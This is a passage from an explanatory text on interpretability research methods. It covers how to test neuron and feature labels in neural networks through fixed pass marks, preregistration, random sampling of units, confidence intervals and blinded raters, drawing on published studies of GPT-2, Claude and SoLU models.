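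If the researchers had announced beforehand that a label needed a correlation of 0.5, "base64" would have failed with its 0.38. They could still have believed the label and explained why, but to claim a pass, they would have had to write a better stand-in that rejects hexadecimal strings and test it on fresh text. Because they announced no threshold, the result counted as neither a pass nor a failure.

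Without a pass mark, researchers may credit the label when the correlation is high and blame the stand-in when it is low. Bricken and colleagues partly avoided this by also examining disagreements for DNA, where the correlation was high. The stand-in was too strict and rejected sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT". In all but two of the disagreements they displayed, the feature correctly indicated DNA.

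Researchers could also test the stand-in program before they test the unit. Someone could mark a few hundred strings as base64 or not, without looking at any activations, and compare the results with the program's output. This would probably have revealed the problem with hexadecimal before anyone had a label to defend.

Most concepts don't allow a stand-in this simple. Bricken and colleagues chose these features partly because the concepts have well-defined sets of characters, and they say it would be hard to write a program that recognises text about fantasy games.

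### Curves and colours

A single correlation mixes several claims together, so you can't tell from a low one which claim failed. Bricken and colleagues therefore set out to show separately that each feature fires only on its concept, fires on most instances of that concept, affects the model's output appropriately, differs from every individual neuron, and has a counterpart in another model. They relate their standard for describing when a feature fires to an earlier project by Cammarata and colleagues (2020) on curve detectors, units in an image network that respond to curved lines.

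That project used three requirements: causality, generality and purity. Roughly, the unit should respond to the curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany them, to many kinds of curves, and to nothing else. A unit that fires only on the rims of plates would lack generality, and one that also fires on printed text would lack purity.

Even with the claims separated, the choice of measure can determine whether a hypothesis passes. Suppose the months neuron fires weakly, at 0.1, on 900 tokens that aren't months, and strongly, at 5, on 100 tokens that are. Months then make up 10% of the tokens on which it fires but 85% of its total activation. Bricken and colleagues look at both kinds of figure for their Arabic feature, using a plot from Cammarata and colleagues that weights each token by its activation. They argue that strong activations matter more because they change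 the model's predictions more, which is a good reason to prefer the weighted figure. But a unit's unrelated responses tend to be weak, and weighting makes them easy to miss, so there is also good reason to count every token equally. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing both figures can therefore either support or reject the hypothesis.

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) requires an interpretation of a colour-responsive unit to meet three criteria, which it calls completeness, falsifiability and relevance. The interpretations of five units met all three. These units come from ResNet50, a convolutional network, and from two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. The tests combined ablation, artificial images with controlled colours, the sorting of natural images into categories, and direct changes to the input.

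Artificial images are especially useful here. In photographs, red often appears on tomatoes and fire engines, so a unit that responds to either object could be mistaken for one that responds to red. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by recolouring a single shape.

Some of the five units are inhibitory, meaning certain colours lower their activation. Top-activating examples would be a poor guide to such a unit. If red lowers its activation, its top examples are pictures without much red, and a person would probably label them by something else they have in common.

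The paper concludes that researchers can rigorously understand at least some single units. This is an existence claim, so five examples are enough to support it. The claim is valuable because many people doubt it. But five examples don't show what proportion of colour-selective units would pass, or how other kinds of unit would do. Curves, colours, DNA and Arabic script are also unusually easy to define and generate. An experimenter can paint any shape red, but would find it harder to write text that differs from other text only in being about fantasy games.

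### Fixing the test in advance

A pass mark protects against convenient explanations only if readers can tell that it was set in advance. Researchers can show this by preregistering, which means recording their hypotheses, tests and pass marks, with a date, before they see the relevant data. Preregistration has long been required for clinical trials, and many psychologists adopted it after discovering how often published results failed to replicate. In a large replication project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat experiments did.

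In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers who run behavioural experiments on language models should preregister them too. For example, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The versions varied the model, the instructions and the question, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results without mentioning the others.

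Researchers who study units have similar freedom. With three collections of text, four thresholds for what counts as firing, three measures and five wordings of the label, a researcher has 180 ways to test one unit. Each test might take a few minutes to run, and if a paper reports only one, readers can't tell whether the researcher tried any of the other 179.

A registration for a unit study has to settle these choices. The researcher should identify the exact version of the network and the unit, and explain how they chose that unit, including how many others they looked at first. The registration should include the exact wording of the label and the program or instructions for deciding whether an input fits it. If a language model will judge the inputs, the registration should include the full prompt, because small changes in wording can change the model's answers. It should also specify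 the test data, the measure, the pass mark and any inputs to exclude.

Finally, the researcher should write down what counts as failure, even if there is already a pass mark. Someone who has predicted only "a correlation above 0.5" can still describe 0.45 as partial support.

It also matters where the researcher keeps the record. An outside organisation runs a public registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, so the researcher doesn't control the date. A dated file in the researcher's own repository is weaker evidence, because version-control software, which tracks changes to files, takes the date of each change from the researcher's computer, and the researcher can rewrite the history before publishing it. A researcher whose predictions fail can also keep the repository private, whereas a registration that is already public stays visible.

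Neither kind of record proves that the researcher hadn't already looked at the unit's activations. When doctors register a clinical trial, its outcomes don't exist yet. But anyone who runs a trained network can see its activations, and a private run leaves no public trace. Vaccaro asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data, which makes cheating riskier but does not prevent it. Researchers who study units can offer stronger assurance by promising to test the label on text that other people publish after the registration date.

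### Pass marks and predictions in two 2026 papers

In recent interpretability papers, Li and Sreedhar (2026) and McCann (2026) committed to numerical tests in advance and reported the failures. Li and Sreedhar's *Natural Ungrokking* studies training, McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* studies the mechanisms inside trained networks, and neither paper tests neuron labels.

Li and Sreedhar found that a small language model can learn a rule and then lose it in the same training run. Early on, their model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", scoring 0.94 on test sentences of this kind. By the end it scored close to zero, because it had reverted to "he", which was more common in its training text. Before reading the data for each test, the researchers recorded their predictions and thresholds in a version-controlled file, which they later released with its dated amendments.

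Of the 42 predictions in the published tally, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be judged. One prediction failed by only 0.008. Without a fixed threshold, most researchers would probably have called it a success.

Li and Sreedhar had also fixed the rules for setting a prediction aside, which addresses the concern that they left eight predictions unjudged to avoid failures. In one experiment, they edited the training text to weaken the pronoun rule, but the edit also damaged abilities it should have left alone. Because of that damage, they didn't count the result as a pass, even though it agreed with their prediction.

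They also registered seven falsifiers, results that would count decisively against a whole hypothesis, and two of these occurred. In one case, a rule failed in just one network, which is enough to refute a universal claim. Some falsifiers were harder to trigger than others. A theory about which rules survive training failed both of its registered predictions, but its falsifier required a near-complete reversal of the expected pattern, which did not happen. Li and Sreedhar therefore kept the general idea and gave up its numerical form. Readers of a preregistered paper should check how bad a result would have had to be to trigger the falsifier.

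McCann set four pass marks for a complete account of a tiny network, with 104,448 parameters, that had learned to process strings of brackets. The main one limited the difference between the network's output and the output the account predicted. The difference was 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reports this as a miss.

Two other pass marks required a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects of changing or removing parts of the network. The planned prediction method extrapolated from the network's sensitivity to very small changes. Across five training runs, it gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity along the path from one activation to another, and the correlations rose above 0.9995.

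The new method's predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from small approximation errors, so the test could no longer fail. McCann acknowledges this and calls the passes tautological. The network also met the remaining pass mark automatically, because McCann had built the account from the network's own weights. When McCann applied the account to separately trained networks, where the tests could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

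A threshold doesn't protect much if the researcher can change the method behind it. For example, a researcher testing a neuron label could register "a correlation of at least 0.5 with a stand-in for months" and later rewrite the stand-in until it matched the neuron's activations. The correlation would be high, but it would no longer be evidence that the neuron responds to months.

### Objections to preregistration

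Critics worry that preregistration would discourage exploration. This matters for research on units, because few people would have predicted the sentiment neuron before Radford and his colleagues found it. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and publish what they find if they label it as exploration. A surprising finding that later passes a registered test is more credible than one that researchers present as if they had expected it. Researchers can also register a plan in stages, for example by promising to collect more text if the unit fires too rarely for a reliable result.

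This reply seems right for neuron labels, because finding a label and testing it are already separate steps. The researcher can read as many top-activating examples as she likes and register only when she has a label to test.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite research in which scientists said that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, but recommended it overall. AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration, so researchers may get little in return for the extra time and stress.

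Horton and colleagues (2023) raised another objection, doubting that preregistration has much benefit when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro sees the low cost as a reason to preregister, because researchers can more easily try dozens of versions and report the best. Registries are now widely accepted for reviews that pool published studies, even though such reviews are also inexpensive to redo.

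An advantage of experiments that need few resources is that sceptics can run them too, which is why many machine-learning researchers regard published code as the natural safeguard. Vaccaro answers that published code reproduces only the version its authors chose to publish, and that reviewers rarely have time to look for others.

Rerunning the test of a unit's label only partly makes up for not knowing what the researchers tried and discarded. If a sceptic runs the published network on new text and the label predicts the unit's activations well, it hardly matters how many labels the researchers tried first. But the rerun doesn't show how many units they discarded. If 999 others failed, the label may be correct for this unit, but the researchers can't use it to suggest that such units are common in the network.

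Researchers could also cheat by exploring until they find a version that works, then registering it as if it were new. Vaccaro's template makes this harder by requiring a history of earlier trials. In an experiment with prompts, for example, researchers would have to say how many wordings they tried before the final one. Vaccaro acknowledges that someone could lie, but others would have a written record to check.

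New data offers better protection, because a result from a lucky search will often fail to repeat. Li and Sreedhar trained several networks from extra random starting points and say they have never examined them. They are keeping these networks to test predictions they have already registered.

A single registered test could still be unrepresentative, even if the researcher is honest. They might happen to pick the one collection of text in which the label works. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of variations and committing to report them all. For neuron labels, the obvious variation is the source of the text, since neuron 221 in BERT seemed to represent something different in every collection.

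Vaccaro cites early evidence from other fields that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers may choose to preregister some kinds of study more than others.

### A registration for the months neuron

To test the label properly, the researcher who found the hypothetical months neuron could submit the following plan to a public registry. The numbers are illustrative, and another researcher might defend stricter or looser ones.

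| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One named neuron in the middle layer of one exact version of the model. |
| How she chose it | She read the top 20 news snippets for each of 500 neurons and picked this one because every snippet contained a month. |
| Label | "Months of the year". This covers the twelve English names and their usual abbreviations, such as "Sept.". A person who has not seen the activations will decide unclear cases, such as "May" at the start of a sentence. |
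| Test data | One million tokens each from news articles, novels and encyclopedia entries, all published after the date of registration. |
| Firing | The neuron fires on a word if its activation there exceeds 10% of the highest value in the original snippets. |
| Claim that it fires only on months | Passes if months make up at least 80% of the words on which it fires, counting every word equally, in each of the three sources. |
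| Claim that it fires on all months | Passes if it fires on at least 70% of the months in each source. |
| Claim that the model uses it | Passes if setting the neuron to zero raises the model's prediction error on the word after a month by at least 2%, and by at least three times as much as on the word after other capitalised words. |
| Rival explanation | The model spreads months over many neurons. She will use the original snippets to find the combination of neurons that best separates months from other words. The rival wins if ablating the combination raises the error after months at least twice as much as ablating the neuron. |
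| Exclusions | Duplicate passages and text in other languages. If a source contains fewer than 200 months, she will report its result as unscoreable. |
| Failure | Missing a pass mark by any amount is a failure. She will report all the results. A reworded label is a new hypothesis and needs new text. |

Each pass mark rules out one way of rescuing the label. Counting every word equally prevents the researcher from switching to total activation if the neuron fires weakly on hundreds of unrelated words. Including abbreviations prevents her from narrowing the label to "months written out in full" if the neuron misses "Sept.". Requiring a pass in every source means that a good result in news can't make up for a bad one in novels.

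In a hypothetical run of her test, months make up 91% of the words on which the neuron fires in news, 88% in encyclopedia entries and 55% in novels, where most of the other words are days of the week. The neuron fires on more than 75% of the months in every source. Setting its activation to zero raises the prediction error on words that follow the name of a month by 0.4%.

The claim that the neuron fires on all months passes by the standard she set. The claim that it fires only on months fails because of the novels, and the claim that the model uses it also fails. If ablating the combination raises the error by 3%, the evidence favors the rival explanation, since that is more than seven times the increase from ablating the neuron.

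If she now prefers "calendar terms", or "months, in news and encyclopedias", she has to register the new label and test it on new text.

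## Choosing units at random

The test of the months neuron can't show what the rest of the layer is like. To learn that, the researcher has to choose neurons at random. A random sample supports a claim about how common a property is, such as "about a third of these neurons have a recognisable theme", whereas a hand-picked example shows only that one such neuron exists.

### How many good examples a layer can supply

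Each feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. Suppose that 1% of the neurons in one of these layers, about 31, are clean, meaning that one short label fits everything that activates the neuron. A paper with a dozen illustrations could show a different clean neuron in each. Every illustration would be genuine, but the paper would look the same as one about a layer in which 90% of the neurons were clean.

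Random sampling would distinguish the two layers. If six neurons were drawn at random from the first layer, the chance that all six were clean would be less than one in a trillion. A random sample of 60 from that layer would contain no clean neurons slightly more than half the time.

The 1% figure is invented, but the share of high-scoring labels was even lower when OpenAI labelled GPT-2, and that still left more than 1,000 good ones to choose from. Autoencoders can have even more units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and the largest had 33,554,432 features. If only one in a million were clean, there would still be about 34 to show. A few good examples are therefore weaker evidence about a larger pool.

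### Deciding which units to sample from

Statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the sampling frame. The share of units that are interpretable depends on which units are in the frame, so two researchers who agree about every unit can still publish different percentages if they use different frames.

Features that never fire are the most obvious ones to exclude. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features were dead in their autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. If 80% of the live features in each autoencoder were interpretable, the interpretable share of all features would be 78%, 52% and 28%.

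It seems fair to leave out dead features, because a feature with no activations has no label to get right or wrong, but whether a feature counts as dead depends on how much text the researchers run. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size, even though it may represent something real and rare. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) counted a feature as alive only if it fired at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. Between 12% and 45% of features passed, depending on the autoencoder. Those percentages look far worse than the figures for Claude, but the stricter test could explain much of the difference.

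Researchers often also exclude features that rarely fire. Bricken and colleagues dropped 168 dead features and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million examples, together 11% of their 4,096 features. Because they gave the counts, readers can work out the worst case. If none of the excluded features were interpretable, the interpretable share of all features would be 11% lower, in relative terms, than the share they measured.

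Stricter filters are harder to correct for. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares methods for training autoencoders by drawing 100 features uniformly at random for each method and having a language model, GPT-4o, score them. It draws only from features that met an activation threshold and appeared in enough contexts, which the paper calls the pool of interpretable features. If the filter removes failures, a method could score highest even if it produced only a few clean features and many failures. Comparisons should therefore report the share of features that pass the filter alongside the average score.

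Researchers can also filter units unintentionally. For *C²R* (2026), researchers sampled 128 features per autoencoder and collected their activations over 2 million tokens. They wrote each label from 15 samples, but a feature that fires once in a million tokens would supply only about two. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how the details of automated labelling affect its scores, notes a small selection bias of this kind, because the choice of text collection determined which features it could score.

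The choice of layer also affects the result. For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had raters judge existing human-written labels for the units of an image classifier and counted a unit as interpretable if the raters agreed with its label. The shares of interpretable units in the first through fifth convolutional layers were 59%, 49%, 64%, 67% and 76%. The share across all five layers was 64%, so sampling only the fifth would overestimate it.

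Researchers can avoid this by sampling from every layer separately and combining the results. If layer $h$ has $N_h$ of the network's $N$ units, and a share $\hat p_h$ of the units sampled from it are interpretable, the estimate for the network is

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

The weights matter when layers differ in size. The first layer of this classifier had 96 units and the third had 384, so drawing 60 from each and taking a simple average would give each unit in the first layer four times as much influence as each unit in the third.

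### Counting units equally or by what they do

In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 units, 900 fire on 0.1% of tokens each, and 70% of those units are interpretable. The other 100 fire on 10% of tokens each, and 20% of those units are interpretable. The interpretable share of the layer is 65% if every unit counts equally, but only 24% if each unit is weighted by how often it fires.

Both figures are correct. Someone who trains autoencoders can use the first to see how many of the features are readable. The second is more useful to someone who wants to interpret what the layer is doing on an ordinary sentence, because most of the active units will be the frequent, unreadable ones.

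A third option is to weight units by how much they affect the network's output, but a few units may then dominate the result. If one unit in a sample of 60 has as much effect as the other 59 combined, and those 59 have equal effects, the weighted share of interpretable units depends mostly on whether that one unit is interpretable. A standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, gives about 4 here. A better method is to draw units with probability proportional to their effect and then count them equally.

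Researchers have to measure a unit's effect on the output, because its activations predict that effect poorly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways to predict how ablating a feature changes a model's output. One used the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a small change in the feature. The other used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. Features selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation. Testing on new prompts matters because some units will always look influential by luck on the prompts used to pick them.

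### How precise a small sample is

Elhage and colleagues judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from each of several language models, and in the ordinary models about 35% passed, or 21 of 60. A different 60 would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval shows how different the true share might plausibly be. For a sample of $n$ units of which a share $\hat p$ pass, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

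where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that the method captures the true share in about 95% of samples. For 21 of 60, it runs from 24% to 48%. So the sample is enough to rule out the claim that most neurons pass, though only just, and it can't tell a quarter from nearly a half.

The size of the layer barely affects the precision of a random sample. A sample of 100 is almost as precise for 34 million features as for 3,072, so studies of large autoencoders don't need much larger samples.

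Comparing two models takes more data. In their largest model, Elhage and colleagues found that 42% of neurons passed with a new design and 33% without it. With 60 neurons from each model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the old design to 26 in favour of the new one. Two models with identical shares would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. Researchers would need about 450 neurons from each model to detect a true difference between 42% and 33% in four studies out of five. A single rater would need 15 to 30 hours to rate all of them at one to two minutes per neuron.

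Even if every sampled unit passes, a sizeable share of the layer could still fail. Suppose 30 randomly chosen units all pass. If a share $f$ of the layer would fail, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is 9.5%. A failure rate of nearly 10% is therefore still compatible with the data. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. In the 2026 study of colour neurons, five colour units met every criterion. Even if they had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

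The researcher who found the months neuron could have used her search through 500 neurons to estimate what share of neurons have a clean theme. If she had drawn the 500 at random and defined a clean theme beforehand, finding one such neuron would have given an interval of 0.04% to 1.1%, or between 1 and 35 neurons in a layer of 3,072.

These intervals account only for sampling error. If the raters see themes everywhere, as the annotators of BERT's random directions did, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting their bias. The intervals also apply only to the network the units came from, and another training run could give different results.

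### Ratings of random and chosen units

To measure how much the method of selection matters, Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0 to 100. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers ablated it, and some example passages. They wrote a description of the unit before rating it.

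The researchers drew some units uniformly at random. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks. In the agreement task, the model chooses the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers estimated how far the model's choice would shift if a unit's activation were replaced with its activation on a version of the sentence with a plural subject. In the biography task, a classifier built on the model distinguishes professors from nurses, and the researchers estimated the effect of setting each unit to zero.

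| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on the agreement task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random features scored 20.2 points higher than random neurons. Features chosen for the biography task scored 28.7 points higher than random features, so selection made more difference than the switch from neurons to features. A paper that compared the chosen features with random neurons would report a gap of 48.9 points, and readers would probably credit all of it to the autoencoder.

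The selection rule did not use the ratings, so the features that scored 81.5 were not cherry-picked. However, the score fairly represents only the features that matter most for one task. It is a poor guide even to other tasks, since features chosen by the same rule for the agreement task scored 62.3. The difference may be partly due to subject matter. Many features in the biography task respond to gendered pronouns and names, which are easy to spot. Agreement depends on grammar, and Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described a feature's topic, such as politics, but missed a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

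Selecting neurons by their effect hardly changed their ratings. This counts against the idea that influential units are always easier to interpret. It also supports the case for features, which were rated higher than neurons under every selection method.

The appendix that reports the ratings doesn't give the number of random features or raters, so it's unclear whether the smaller gaps are more than sampling error. With 30 random features, sampling error could move their average by up to 18 points in the worst case, where every rating was close to 0 or 100. The biography gap of 28.7 is too large for that error to explain, but the agreement gap of 9.5 might not be. The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine-learning researchers recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. Marks and colleagues say this certainly influenced the results.

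Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, so their sampling frame included coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Templeton and colleagues don't consider these coordinates especially meaningful, so including them may have lowered the neurons' average rating. The choice may affect other comparisons too. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance on agreement, but fewer than 100 components when they used features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked at neurons inside the feed-forward layers and found them as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. That result concerns how few units an explanation needs, so it doesn't show how people would rate those neurons.

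### Scoring every unit

Sampling saves human labour, so it is unnecessary when a method needs no human labour for each unit. In *Network Dissection*, a program compares every unit in a layer with every concept on the list. For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the image regions in the top 0.5% of its activations and called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap score exceeded 0.04. The 0.04 threshold is lenient, but they report that changing it did not affect the ranking of networks.

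With a complete count, they could test whether the units of a layer match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of those units do. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, replacing each unit with a combination of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a network could use it equally well, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The BERT annotators found no such drop, but they studied a different network, and matching a fixed list of concepts seems to be a stricter test than having a person look for a theme.

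Scoring every unit in a layer removes sampling error for that layer, but researchers still have to make other choices, such as which layer to compare and what to measure. Most of the comparisons between networks used only the last convolutional layer, and the main measure was the number of distinct concepts matched, not the share of units that matched one. Tripling the width of a layer to 768 units raised the number of distinct concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. A wide layer can therefore match more concepts than a narrow one even if a smaller proportion of its units match anything.

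### Whether random units are worth studying

Many researchers would object that a random unit is usually unimportant. The autoencoders of Marks and colleagues had a total of more than 600,000 features, and fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. A random sample of 60 features would have at most about a 1% chance of including one of these. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare feature, such as the one Templeton and colleagues found for the Golden Gate Bridge. A random sample of 100 features from the same autoencoder would have about a 1 in 335,000 chance of including it.

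The objection is right about searching. Somebody looking for the cause of a behaviour should follow the effects, and somebody looking for features related to deception should look where deception occurs in the text. The objection is also a good reason to weight by effect, but not to choose units because their top examples look tidy. The ablations by Morcos and colleagues showed that a tidy unit isn't necessarily an important one.

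A random sample is still useful to a researcher who studies only influential units. The score of 81.5 would be hard to interpret without the 52.8 for random features, because almost all features might have been easy to read.

### Reporting a random sample beside the chosen cases

Templeton and colleagues studied both hand-picked and random units. They began with four features they had chosen for their straightforward interpretations, and warned that these were not representative. Later they inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by eye and found the neurons much less interpretable. They then drew 100 of each at random, had Claude 3 Opus label every unit, and used the labels to predict activations on new text. The features again did significantly better than the neurons on average.

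When a paper presents both a random sample and hand-picked examples, readers still need to check that both come from the same set of units. The Golden Gate Bridge feature belongs to the autoencoder with 34 million features, but Templeton and colleagues used a random subset from the one with 1 million to check whether features merely copy neurons. In that subset, 82% of features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. The result may well hold for the larger autoencoder, but the sample doesn't establish it.

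Samples of about 100 units seem common when a language model does the judging. *ScopeSAE* uses 100 per method, and *C²R* uses 128 per autoencoder. If half of 100 random units pass a yes-or-no test, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all units that would pass runs from about 40% to 60%. With a sample of 1,000, the number of image features in *From Activation to Intervention*, the interval would run from about 47% to 53%.

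Studies with human participants tend to use far fewer units. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study with 21 initial participants and only two features, one that responded to leafless branches and one that responded to bodies of water. The researchers selected them from the features with the highest activations on a set of bird photographs, and stopped at two because even these took participants 25 minutes on average.

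With this design, the researchers learn a good deal about how people differ but almost nothing about differences between features. For the same effort, they could have given each participant a different random pair of features and covered 42 features, but with only one opinion on each. Showing each feature to two or three people is a sensible compromise.

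## Labelling units without knowing where they came from

Random sampling stops researchers from filling a sample with tidy units, but someone, often one of the paper's authors, still has to decide which sampled units are tidy. Many units are borderline, and an author who knows that a borderline unit came from the paper's proposed method may lean towards calling it tidy.

A slight bias in a rater can create a difference between two models. Suppose that a fair rater would pass 35% of the neurons in each of two identical models. If a rater judges the old model fairly but passes one in seven of the neurons that should fail in the new one, the new model scores 44%. Elhage and colleagues found a gap of the same size, nine points, between the two versions of their largest model, but they had blinded their raters to guard against this bias.

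### What to hide from a rater

Researchers can hide several things, and each protects against a different bias. The examples in the table use the hypothetical months neuron.

| What the rater does not know | Bias this removes | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model or method the unit came from | Favouring one side of a comparison | The rater overlooks two odd snippets because the neuron comes from the new model. |
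| The label the authors have in mind | Reading the examples so that they fit | Having heard "months", the rater doesn't notice that most of the snippets contain full dates. |
| An automatic score for the unit | Anchoring on a number | The rater sees a score of 0.9 and looks for reasons to agree with it. |
| What other raters answered | Conformity | A hesitant rater copies a confident one. |

Hiding the source only works if the units come from at least two sources. If every unit is a feature from the same autoencoder, the rater knows where it came from even if the screen doesn't show it. Researchers can fix this by mixing in units from elsewhere, such as ordinary neurons or random directions.

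A rater who doesn't know the intended label has to think of one, which is harder than agreeing with one. The raters for *Network Dissection* only had to agree or disagree with existing labels. Someone who sees the label "horizontal lines" might agree with it even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. This method therefore probably gives a higher share of interpretable units than having raters write their own labels.

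Raters also have to work separately for their answers to be independent. In a 2024 study of features from attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, two authors inspected 30 randomly chosen features together. Discussion may help raters catch each other's mistakes, but it produces one opinion per feature, and nobody can tell afterwards whether both raters would have reached it alone.

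Whoever decides whether an input fits a label should not see the unit's activation on that input. Otherwise, they tend to read an ambiguous "May" as a month when the months neuron fires on it and as a person's name when it doesn't.

Blinding matters most when the raters are authors, because they have something to gain from the result. Authors are useful raters because they know what units look like and are willing to spend days on the work, but they are also the most likely to recognise where a unit came from.

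Outside researchers have less at stake in a result, but they are not blinded if they know where the units came from. Neel Nanda, who was not an author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, repeated its main experiment on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues published his comment with their paper. His result makes it less likely that their enthusiasm explains their own result. But he had trained the autoencoder himself, so he knew that he was looking at features.

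### The blinded test of 660 neurons

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find out whether a change to the design of a language model would make its neurons easier to interpret. In an ordinary model, each neuron in a feed-forward layer computes its activation from its own input alone. The new design, called a softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons of a layer compete. If $\mathbf{x}$ lists the inputs to all the neurons, their activations are

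$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} * \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $*$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become activations of roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the strong neurons silence the weak ones. A lone strong input, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter for each neuron. The researchers hoped that this would push the model to give each concept a neuron of its own instead of spreading it thinly over many.

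To test this, they trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, one with SoLU and one without. The largest models had about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of these ten models and another 60 from an extra 16-layer model, for a total of 660. The extra model had the normalisation step that they had added to the SoLU models, but not SoLU itself.

Three of the authors rated the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from, and applied their 80% rule to the strongest firings. At one to two minutes per neuron, that amounts to 11 to 22 hours of rating.

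In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. With 240 neurons of each kind, that gap is much too large to be due to chance. The gap at 64 layers, between 33% and 42%, is the only one small enough to be due to chance. The extra 16-layer model came out about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of its size, which suggests that the normalisation step accounts for some of the improvement, but 60 neurons are too few to estimate how much.

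Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker result in the largest model. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person can't recognise in a minute or two, or something about very deep models may reduce the benefit of SoLU. Blinding can't distinguish between these explanations, but giving the raters ten minutes per neuron might. If the concepts were just harder to recognise, the pass rate for SoLU neurons should rise with the extra time.

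For the smaller models, this is good evidence that SoLU neurons look easier to interpret on a quick inspection, and that the authors' preference for their own design did not produce the difference. But the measure covers only strong firings, and the authors later lost confidence that neurons that are easy to interpret when they fire strongly are easy to interpret in general, at least in models designed to make strong firings interpretable.

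SoLU preserves strong activations and shrinks weak ones, and the raters judged the strong ones. A normalisation step after SoLU rescales the activations of the whole layer, so when all of them are weak, it makes them larger again. The rest of the model can then use information that was barely visible to the raters, who saw activations recorded before this step. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model passed concepts through in this way. If so, the blinded raters correctly described the activations they saw, but SoLU still hadn't removed the other concepts from the neurons.

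The most direct evidence for the smuggling came from an unblinded experiment. One author took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples, taken before and after the normalisation step, by whether they fitted that label. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the step. The paper warns that this check was informal and might be biased.

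The result reflected badly on the team's own design, which makes wishful thinking less likely, but the author who sorted the snippets was testing something the team already suspected. Someone could easily have blinded the check by shuffling the thousand snippets and removing the activations, so that he judged each snippet without knowing which group it belonged to.

### Rating weak activations as well as strong ones

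Anthropic's next blinded rating corrected the main fault of the SoLU study, which was judging units mainly by their top examples. Bricken and colleagues compared features from a sparse autoencoder with the neurons of the same layer. They divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. The rater formed one hypothesis about the unit, then scored each sampled interval separately against it.

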